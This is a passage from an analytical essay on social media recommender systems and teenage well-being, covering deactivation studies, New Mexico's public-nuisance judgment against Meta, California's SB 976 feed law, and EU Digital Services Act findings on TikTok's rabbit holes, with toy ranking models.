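| Facebook's arrival at US colleges, 2004–05 | Access to the site | Students' mental health got worse | No, there was no news feed yet |
| Deactivation study published in 2020 | Four weeks off Facebook | Well-being up by about 0.09 standard deviations | No |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | Five more weeks off than the control group | Emotional state up by 0.060 | No |
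| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | Five more weeks off than the control group | Emotional state up by 0.041 | No |
| Instagram's holdout group, 2021 | Half a year of safety and product changes | Fewer reports of violent images, more privacy worries | Only in part |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | The ranking formula | No difference in general well-being after six months | Yes |

If Facebook could harm students before it had a feed to rank, as the first row suggests, some of the harm probably comes from seeing other people's lives at all, and a better algorithm won't remove it. People can also develop habits they struggle to control without personalization. Stray and colleagues note that researchers have found this with broadcast television. The only study in the table that changed ranking alone found no effect on well-being, but it compared two formulas that both relied on engagement,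 so we can't use it to predict what would happen to a 14-year-old girl whose feed stopped showing her diet videos.

### Refusing a request for diet videos

Suppose that she, or an adult user, has asked for those videos, and the platform can infer an eating disorder. Critics call it paternalistic to withhold the videos, because the company would be overruling people's choices for their own good. This objection is much stronger when the user has typed the request than when a feed merely stops offering the videos, since somebody always decides what goes into a feed and no one is entitled to a particular suggestion.

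Different measures of well-being can give conflicting results here. The user wants the videos and may feel calmer while watching, so a survey that evening could show a good result. A doctor who tracked the same person's weight and heart rate for three months might find a serious decline. Bejar's button for unwanted content would also miss the problem, because the user wants the content.

One defence of intervening is that illness can distort a person's choices. Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is badly informed or not fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even a clear-headed choice. Intervening when someone has an eating disorder plausibly counts as soft paternalism. Many people also want help controlling their own habits. In a 2021 experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, people who could set limits on their future screen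 time later used social media less. If someone chose such a limit while well, enforcing it later follows their own wishes.

But the platform may be wrong about who is ill. Suppose a million people ask for diet videos and 5% of them have an eating disorder. Software that detects 80% of those 50,000 people, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, will flag 40,000 people who are ill and 47,500 who aren't. More than half of the refusals would go to healthy people, and the company would have made a guess about the health of all 87,500. A refusal might also push someone who is ill to a site with worse advice and no offer of help.

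A milder option than refusing the search is for the platform to answer it, show where to get help, and keep it from shaping the feed. The last step matters because a system trained on engagement may treat a request for one diet video as a request for a hundred and recommend them for weeks. An adult who wants them in the feed could turn them back on. This leaves the choice with the user and removes most of the danger the recommender adds, so the paternalism objection doesn't seem strong enough to rule out this approach.

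For children, the objection is weaker still, since most people accept that adults should sometimes overrule a 13-year-old. The dispute is about which adults should do so. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal*, David Greene (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that only parents can loosen the 2026 settlement's limits on teenagers, and that parents receive a great deal of information about their child's online life. A teenager who looks for support online because of problems at home would have reason to fear both. But some young people asked for such protections. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that hidden like counts and the option to turn off algorithmic feeds were things "young people have demanded for years".

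A platform could also stop recommending diet videos to anyone under 16. It would then not need to guess who has an eating disorder, and healthy teenagers would lose little. But it would have to guess who is under 16, and Greene also objects that the settlement makes all users, including adults, go through age estimation.

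## New Mexico's case against Meta and California's feed law: protecting minors and free expression

A company can voluntarily stop recommending diet videos to 13-year-olds, but two laws that protect online services limit when American courts and legislatures can force it to. In August 2026 two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about what those laws allow. On 5 August a federal judge in San Jose let California restrict personalized feeds for minors. The next day a state judge in Santa Fe ruled that Meta had helped cause a mental-health crisis among New Mexico's teenagers, but refused to order Meta to change how its algorithms rank posts.

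### Two barriers and a way round them

One barrier is Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. The Rohingya women's case failed because of it. The other is the US First Amendment, which protects the speech of companies as well as people from government restriction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared platforms that remove or demote posts under their own written standards to newspaper editors who decide what to print. The San Jose judge accepts that such moderation is protected expression in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026).

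Lawyers for teenagers try to avoid both Section 230 and the First Amendment by suing over the design of the product, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A company can make an app safer without deleting anyone's posts, so a duty to make it safer arguably doesn't treat the company as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. And if design is conduct and not speech, the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

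On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million in total. According to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), the trial judge had let the case proceed because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that on 9 June a judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict.

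In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick argues that the distinction between design and content is false. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted, he reasons, so the harm must come from the content. The example shows that the features need interesting content to work, but not that the same posts would do as much harm without the features. Some features can also do harm regardless of content, as when a notification wakes a teenager at 2 a.m.

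The objection is stronger against recommendations, because recommending means choosing among posts. Courts have classified that choice in at least three ways, and who wins depends largely on the classification.

| What a court takes recommending to be | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing users' posts (the Rohingya case) | Protects the company | Made no difference to the result |
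| The company's own expression (*Anderson v. TikTok*, 2024) | Doesn't protect it | Should protect it |
| Product design or automatic prediction (the August 2026 rulings) | Doesn't protect it from liability, in New Mexico | Doesn't protect it, in California |

In the *Anderson* case, TikTok's algorithm had promoted a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old, who died imitating it. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, didn't apply. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a note from the law firm Crowell, explains that a company that loses Section 230 protection this way might be expected to gain First Amendment protection, but that the California ruling puts this in doubt. If other courts follow the approach in the bottom row of the table, companies could lose both protections.

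On 10 August 2026, Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok lost an appeal that relied on Section 230 to stop thousands of addiction suits, CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports. The Ninth Circuit, which also decided the Rohingya case, didn't clarify the matter because it held that it had no authority to hear the appeal yet. Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give immunity from being sued, the judges reasoned, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The companies can therefore raise the defence again. The same order let a trial of several states' claims against Meta go ahead that week, as the California Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

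### What New Mexico proved

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the case into two parts. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury had to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. On 24 March 2026 it found 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. By comparison, 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram monthly in March 2024, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court.

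Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided, without a jury, whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, such as smoke from a junkyard. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid adopted the comparison but ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

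Instagram's 2021 survey couldn't show whether suggested accounts helped strangers find teenagers, but other evidence concerned the recommender directly. According to an internal document from June 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many teenagers Instagram recommended to other adults. In 2020 an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. This is more damaging, because the employee attributed the connections to the feature.

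Judge Biedscheid also accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental-health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. That estimate relies on survey data adjusted for other influences, and the large deactivation trial described earlier found such methods unreliable. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Biedscheid reduced what Meta had to pay partly for that reason, but held that a company can't escape responsibility just because others contributed to the harm.

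Meta's prevalence reports did not help its defence. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that they were hard to reach from the apps and didn't adequately inform the public about the risks to young people. One expert testified that the figures measure what Meta can detect, which may differ from what teenagers experience.

### What the judge changed and what he left alone

Meta must pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that don't exist yet. The order also requires Meta to change its apps for users in New Mexico.

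| Feature | Order for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions for messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Suggested accounts | Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
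| Warnings | A weekly banner linking to safety information, plus a daily information screen for a new user's first 30 days |
| Autoplay, endless scrolling and the ranking of posts | No change |

Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. They would have to cut their use by more than a third, though they could spend those hours on YouTube or TikTok, which the order doesn't cover.

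Paragraph 173 confirms that the judge refused to touch the ranking. It grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Biedscheid gave several reasons:

- The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", with nothing objective to measure. Granting them would be like putting the factory in receivership.
- They would directly change how Meta displays posts, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.
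- Meta's competitors use the same kind of recommendations and weren't in court. Restricting Meta alone could make its platforms unviable, so the judge thought rules for the whole industry should come from legislatures or regulators.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimize for educational goals, ask users more often what they truly value, and measure value over the long run. These are sensible ideas, but a judge couldn't easily tell whether Meta had complied with any of them, a problem with vague requests that alignment researchers would recognize. Like an employment contract, a court order has to leave out whatever the court can't verify. It can include a rule about notifications, because anyone can check whether a teenager got one at midnight.

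However, the order bans recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults, which restricts a recommender, so "no relief" about algorithms is slightly too broad a description. Biedscheid considered connections between minors and such adults the greatest source of exploitation. The ban fits his reasoning because it doesn't affect posts.

Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design, yet it would probably prevent a court from ordering a different one. These outcomes are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that a company that pays for the damage remains free to choose its own ranking. But the harm from "rabbit holes", which the judge also found, may then continue, and the main protection against it would be an information screen on how to reset the algorithm.

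Meta's obligations last five years, and the clock stops during any appeal if the company posts a bond. (The $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won in October 2026 belongs to a different case, about user data, which Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, describe.)

### What California calls an addictive feed

California's legislature did what Biedscheid thought a court shouldn't. Its 2024 law SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, applies to services of any size on which "addictive" feeds are a significant part. The law defines a feed as addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritizes several pieces of user-shared media based on information that the user provided or that is associated with the user or their device. The definition excludes search results, private messages, and posts from creators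 the user has expressly asked to see.

A service may not give such a feed to someone it knows to be a minor unless a parent consents. Even with consent, the default limit is an hour a day, which a parent can change. Parents must also be able to set a default feed that uses nothing about the child except age. From 1 January 2027, companies must assess whether each user is a minor, and not knowing that a user is a minor no longer exempts them.

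The definition depends on what data goes into the ranking, not on what the ranking rewards or whether anyone becomes addicted. In the scoring formula, it removes the user $u$ from the predictions:

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_k w_k \, P(\text{reaction } k \mid i)+\sum_j v_j \, s_j(i)$$

Under California's law, a company could apparently still rank posts from the accounts a teenager follows by how people in general react to them, with any weights it likes. A columnist's angry remark can still appear above a beach photograph if more people reply to it. But a feed that predicted which posts a teenager would endorse on reflection would count as addictive, because it would use the teenager's data. The law therefore makes feeds less closely tailored to each child, but it doesn't distinguish between good and bad personalization.

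NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and YouTube, challenged the law first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that each company's feed needed its own assessment, because feeds range from ones that express a platform's message to ones that reflect "users' revealed preferences". NetChoice couldn't bring those individual claims for its members, and it hadn't shown that the feed rules were unconstitutional in enough cases for the court to strike them down altogether. The companies then sued separately.

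In 2024, at an earlier stage of NetChoice's case, Davila blocked the law's default limits on night-time access and notifications but let the feed rules stand. In New Mexico, Biedscheid instead left the feed alone and banned night-time notifications, because they have little to do with content. The United States will not have a settled rule about which features count as speech until higher courts decide.

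### A mirror or an editor?

Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) describes the company's feeds as the work of employees who write moderation policies and design algorithms to curate other people's content. TikTok and YouTube made similar claims. Each company said its feed conveys a message, which Davila summarized as roughly "we think you will find this content interesting".

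The judge wasn't persuaded that a personalized feed conveys a message. In his view, nobody at the company decides what is interesting, because a model predicts it from the user's behaviour. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform doesn't show someone a series of cat videos because its executives think cats are good, whereas it removes hate speech because people there have decided that hate speech is bad. He also found that moderation and personalization can be separated, since moderation determines which posts are eligible and personalization then ranks them.

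The mirror comparison leaves out the weights a recommender uses. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a significant comment as thirty likes, a weight the company chose and that didn't reflect any particular person's interests. Ranking formulas also include quality terms, so some judgments about content happen in the ranking itself, and the two are less separate than the judge suggests.

But a choice can affect what people see without being a message. A high weight on comments shows that Facebook wanted comments, but is little evidence of what it thought of any post. A better basis for the ruling than the mirror analogy is that SB 976 leaves the weights, quality terms and moderation to the company and takes away only the data about the child. The companies' best reply is that they can't recommend something to a particular person without knowing about them. They cited a 2011 case in which the Supreme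 Court struck down limits on using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Davila answered that the drug companies already had a sales message and used the records to make it more effective, whereas a personalized feed could contain anything.

California's case also depends on treating the feed as harmful conduct. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". The privacy group EPIC (2026), which supported the state in court, offers a way to reconcile this claim with the idea that a feed mirrors children's own interests. It describes the companies' use of engagement features as a "content-agnostic, harmful choice". A company that doesn't care what its ranking promotes has a weak claim to be an editor, and the same indifference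 can put a dangerous video in front of a child. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state told the court about a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed.

But the ruling isn't evidence that feeds do harm. California would have had to justify the law only if the companies had first shown that it probably restricted protected speech. They didn't show this, so the judge didn't have to weigh the research on harm.

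### What minors may lose

People have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and the companies also argued on their users' behalf. Minors have First Amendment rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) objects that the SB 976 ruling damages minors' "ability to efficiently view lawful content they seemingly enjoy".

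Calvert's word "efficiently" matters because the law removes no posts. A teenager can still search for a subject and follow the people who write about it. The loss falls mainly on teenagers who don't yet know what to search for. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that social media helps members of marginalized communities form connections when they have no safe community offline. A gay teenager with hostile parents is unlikely to ask them to approve a personalized feed. This loss is real, though smaller than the loss a ban on the content would cause. Davila refused to block the feed rules.

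The companies have appealed. On 21 August the judge declined to suspend the rules during the appeal because complying would not cause the companies irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). On 10 September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. California filed its answer on 6 October.

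In November the same companies challenged a newer California law, AB 1709, which bans addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). The privacy group EPIC considers the new suits mostly a repeat of the arguments that failed in August (*Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*). The suits could still succeed, because a ban gives parents less say than a default they can change, and because the Ninth Circuit may disagree with the August ruling.

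### Constitutional rights and human rights

The First Amendment and international human-rights law both protect expression, but they treat companies differently. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Meta can't violate a teenager's First Amendment rights by hiding posts or recommending harmful ones. Meta can, however, use its own First Amendment rights to challenge a law meant to protect that teenager. Under the UN Guiding Principles, both Meta and the state have responsibilities towards the teenager.

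Judges and human-rights lawyers also ask different questions. In the California case, nearly everything depended on whether a feed is expression. Once the judges decided it was not, they did not have to consider whether an hour a day was a reasonable default. A human-rights lawyer would go more quickly to the test for limits on expression. SB 976 is a public rule and protecting children's health is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality, including whether the state needs to restrict all personalization, even kinds that might help, and whether it could protect children without checking everyone's age. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, the lawyer would consider both the child's best interests and the child's freedom to seek and receive information.

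American law can still reach some of the same results on other grounds. Biedscheid ordered Meta to repair harm "to the extent of its contributions", which is close to what the Guiding Principles expect of a company that contributes to abuse. The money was awarded under state consumer and nuisance law, without any finding about human rights. Section 230 barred that kind of claim by the Rohingya women.

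European courts have been more willing to require changes to the feed itself. Roya's *Change in Content Display on Instagram and Facebook in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that a Dutch appeals court upheld an order that Meta let users see posts chronologically.

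## TikTok and the EU Digital Services Act: all the frames in one legal duty

The Dutch order about chronological feeds enforces part of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law from 2022. The act's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are all covered. Each must look for the harm its service may do to society, reduce that harm, and pay an auditor to check the work. This resembles the due diligence expected of companies under the UN Guiding Principles, except that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company that neglects it.

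### Four groups of risk

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms that come from the design, functioning or use of a service. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. They must also consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The act sorts the risks into four groups, which only partly match the five frames.

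| Group of risks | Frames it draws on | A similar harm in the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Integrity, where the law and a platform's rules forbid the same thing | Incitement against the Rohingya |
| Fundamental rights, including expression, privacy, non-discrimination and the rights of the child | Human rights, and fairness through non-discrimination | Job adverts that reach mostly men; Arabic posts that Meta wrongly removed |
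| Civic discourse, elections and public security | Human rights and integrity, each in part | Party posts that turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being | Well-being | Teenagers who feel worse about themselves |

The third group of risks covers more than an integrity team would, because harsh attacks on opponents can damage civic discourse without breaking any rule. Companies must also consider how their recommenders, moderation, advertising systems and terms of service influence each risk, and they must account for regional and linguistic differences. A similar duty in Myanmar would have made Facebook look at Burmese posts separately in 2017, when a worldwide average hid the problem.

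Alignment has no clear place in the list, because the law starts from harms and leaves the rest of the objective to the company. A company doesn't have to ask whether its feed gives people what they want, and a feed could waste everyone's time without creating a systemic risk, as long as nobody was seriously harmed. Fairness has a narrow place. Non-discrimination protects a woman who is never shown a mechanic's vacancy, but it offers little to a folk singer who gets fewer plays than an equally good rival.

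Article 35 requires companies to mitigate each risk they identify with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to that risk. The text published by the Council of the EU lists possible measures, from changing the interface to testing and adapting the recommender. Companies must pay particular attention to how a measure affects fundamental rights. For example, deleting every video about sadness would stop people from seeing too many of them, but it would also restrict lawful speech about grief.

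The *Digital Services Act* gives users two rights. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

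The duties to disclose ranking criteria and to offer a feed without profiling are the closest the act comes to alignment, and neither goes very far. Changing only the weight on likes reversed the order of the beach photograph and the angry political remark, although the list of criteria stayed the same. So a company can disclose its criteria and still leave users unable to tell what its feed rewards. Only a few percent of people change their settings, so an optional feed without profiling won't protect many of the people the default feed harms.

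### Endless scrolling and public accounts

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission may then issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. By early December, it had not issued a final decision on any of the 2026 findings against TikTok or Meta.

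On 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

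The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. In its public summary, the Commission cites research that such design "may lead to compulsive behaviour" but does not estimate how much TikTok's features add. The accusation about the risk assessment is easier to support. The Commission says TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, and compulsive use seems hard to assess without figures like these.

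The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll and similar features over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available means.

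On 10 July, the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Meta, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). It told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the maximum fine at around $12 billion. The Commission is still investigating separately whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommendations draw people into narrow streams of harmful content.

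The second finding against TikTok, on 24 July, concerned privacy. Minors can make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account may be able to see their videos. TikTok can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. The European Commission asked TikTok to show minors' videos by default only to users they have accepted, and to stop recommending them in the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos (*Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the current settings expose children to "predators, to grooming and to cyberbullying" (McNeil, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, 2026). TikTok said it would review the findings and engage constructively.

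This goes further than the New Mexico order, which bars Meta only from recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to. It also limits minors' reach more. A 17-year-old singer could still share songs with a wider audience on TikTok, but the feed, where most strangers would find them, wouldn't recommend them. The act protects both the child's privacy and freedom of expression but has no rule for weighing one against the other.

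### How a feed narrows

On 6 November the Commission addressed the recommender itself. People call it a rabbit hole when a feed gradually narrows what it shows someone to similar, and sometimes more extreme, items. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

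A small model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that on Monday a tenth of a user's videos are about dieting, and that the user watches each of them for twice as long as any other video. The next day, the feed gives dieting the share of videos that it had of the viewing time. If $s$ is today's share, tomorrow's is:

$$s' = \frac{2s}{2s+(1-s)}=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

The share rises from 10% on Monday to 18% on Tuesday, then 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%, and reaches 88% on Sunday. The user never searched for a diet video or tapped "like". They may have watched for longer because the videos upset them, but the formula counts every second the same way. TikTok's real system is more complicated and has safeguards against repetition, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but not its actual speed.

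TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out videos on themes that may do harm when someone watches many of them. In the model, a limit of one diet video in five would stop the rise on Wednesday. But a person who watches 200 videos a day would still see 40 about dieting, so how well dispersion protects them depends largely on where the company sets the limit.

According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They concluded that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The officials keep their test methods secret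 so that platforms can't game them. That is sensible for a regulator, but it means nobody outside the case can yet check how often the tests found a rabbit hole or how long one lasted.

Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026) reports TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works. TikTok also said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. However, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), when a user presses the button to see less of something, the algorithm gives viewing time priority over that choice.

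In another invented example, a "not interested" button works as designed but doesn't change which video ranks first. A feed gives each video one point per predicted second of viewing, plus ten points multiplied by the chance of a like. Tapping "not interested" takes ten points off similar videos. The user will probably watch a diet video for 40 seconds, with a 2% chance of liking it, and a football clip for 25 seconds, with a 5% chance of liking it. The diet video therefore scores 40.2 and the football clip 25.5. If the user has tapped "not interested" on a similar diet video, the score of 40.2 drops to 30.2, which still ranks first.

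| What the score includes | Diet video | Football clip |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time and likes | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| The same, after a tap on "not interested" in diet videos | 30.2 | 25.5 |
| Likes and the tap, without viewing time | −9.8 | 0.5 |

The diet video stays on top after the tap because viewing time outweighs the user's stated wish. When the company removes viewing time from the score, the football clip comes first.

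That is one of the changes the Commission wants. It also wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. "Rely more on explicit preferences" is as vague as the requests that the New Mexico judge turned down, since nobody has said how much more. A ban on using viewing time is more precise, and an auditor with access to the code could check whether TikTok complies.

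### When interest and well-being disagree

The feed that is 88% diet videos succeeds by the usual measures of engagement, because the recommender correctly predicted what would hold the user's attention. The same feed fails under the well-being frame if the user ends the week feeling worse about their body. This can happen even if no classifier fails and no advertiser or author behaves badly.

An integrity team would find nothing to correct either. The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which one official called the "least harmful" category of content. Each could look harmless alone, but the investigators thought the harm came from watching hundreds or thousands in a row. Measuring prevalence or moderating videos one at a time would miss that harm.

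Under the alignment frame, the verdict depends on which preference counts. The user's viewing time suggests an interest in diet videos, but they have also tapped "not interested". Even deliberate reactions can be ambiguous. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by a German digital-rights group, notes that people like or share some videos because they think a subject deserves attention, and save others to examine critically later. The algorithm treats all these reactions as interest. Alignment is missing from the act's list of risks, but the Commission's remedy is largely the one an alignment researcher would suggest.

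The remedy has limits. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for diet videos, and a feed that followed explicit preferences more closely would supply them. Likes, comments and shares are also engagement, so a feed that ignored viewing time could still narrow around whatever a user reacts to most. It might also work less well for people who watch a lot but rarely tap anything, because it would have little data on what they like.

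There is also less evidence of harm than of repetition. The Commission's psychologists can judge what a stream of body-image videos is likely to do to a vulnerable person, but that judgment does not measure what TikTok's ranking did to its users. No study discussed so far isolates that effect, and the large deactivation trial found only small average gains when people left Instagram. However, a company's legal duty to assess "actual or foreseeable" effects does not depend on proof of cause, and TikTok had foreseen this effect in its own risk report.

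### What the risk reports measure

TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds TikTok's 2025 risk report fairly frank about it. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video follows the rules. The report is weaker on how large the risk is.

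TikTok gives a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which covers rabbit holes along with long hours of use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, so the overall risk is medium-high, which falls to medium once TikTok accounts for its safeguards. A reader can't tell whether rabbit holes alone would rate high or low, or whether the rating would differ between a 14-year-old and an adult.

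Isola also examines the evidence for the drop to medium. Part of that evidence is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok's report describes safeguards but gives little information on the sequences of videos that people see. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and it reports how many people use its tools without showing what the tools achieve.

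| What the report offers | What would show that the risk had fallen |
|---|---|
| One rating for all engagement risks | Separate ratings for rabbit holes, by age |
| Removals of rule-breaking videos | How many similar, permitted videos a user sees in a row |
| A statement that dispersion limits repetition | The limit, and how often feeds exceed it |
| Numbers of people who use a tool | What they saw before and after using it |

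TikTok should be able to produce much of this. Martin describes an internal review, revealed by Bloomberg, into the death of a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else could show how far the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether people fared better, though one death can't establish what the feed caused. Collecting such evidence also raises an ethical problem, because the company could do so only by leaving millions of people without a protection.

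Meta's reports also raise doubt about whether a yearly assessment changes anything. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam adverts that had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual reports. If the Commission is right, Meta met its reporting duty for years without solving a problem it had described.

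To counter weak self-assessment, the act requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. Auditors may not take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and the company must give them all relevant data. That access is an improvement on the American settlement over housing adverts, under which Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The company then has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out or to explain why it won't.

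But an audit can only be as exact as the duty it checks. Unlike the housing settlement, Article 35 sets no numerical limits. It requires mitigation to be effective but doesn't specify how many diet videos in a row are too many. An auditor could confirm that TikTok has a dispersion model, has tested it and has a rating for the risk, and still have no standard by which to fail the company. A numerical limit for rabbit holes would provide that standard, but it would also give the company a reason to meet the limit and ignore whatever it didn't cover.

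### Broad risks and lawful speech

A vague duty is also a risk for users. Almost any heated argument could have a "foreseeable" negative effect on civic discourse, and almost any account of an illness could upset somebody. A company that doesn't know what the duty covers can protect itself by removing or demoting whatever looks risky. If it does too little, it may be fined up to 6% of its turnover, while wrongly removing a post usually annoys only one user. The objection is that broad categories therefore push companies to suppress lawful speech, even if no official orders a post's removal.

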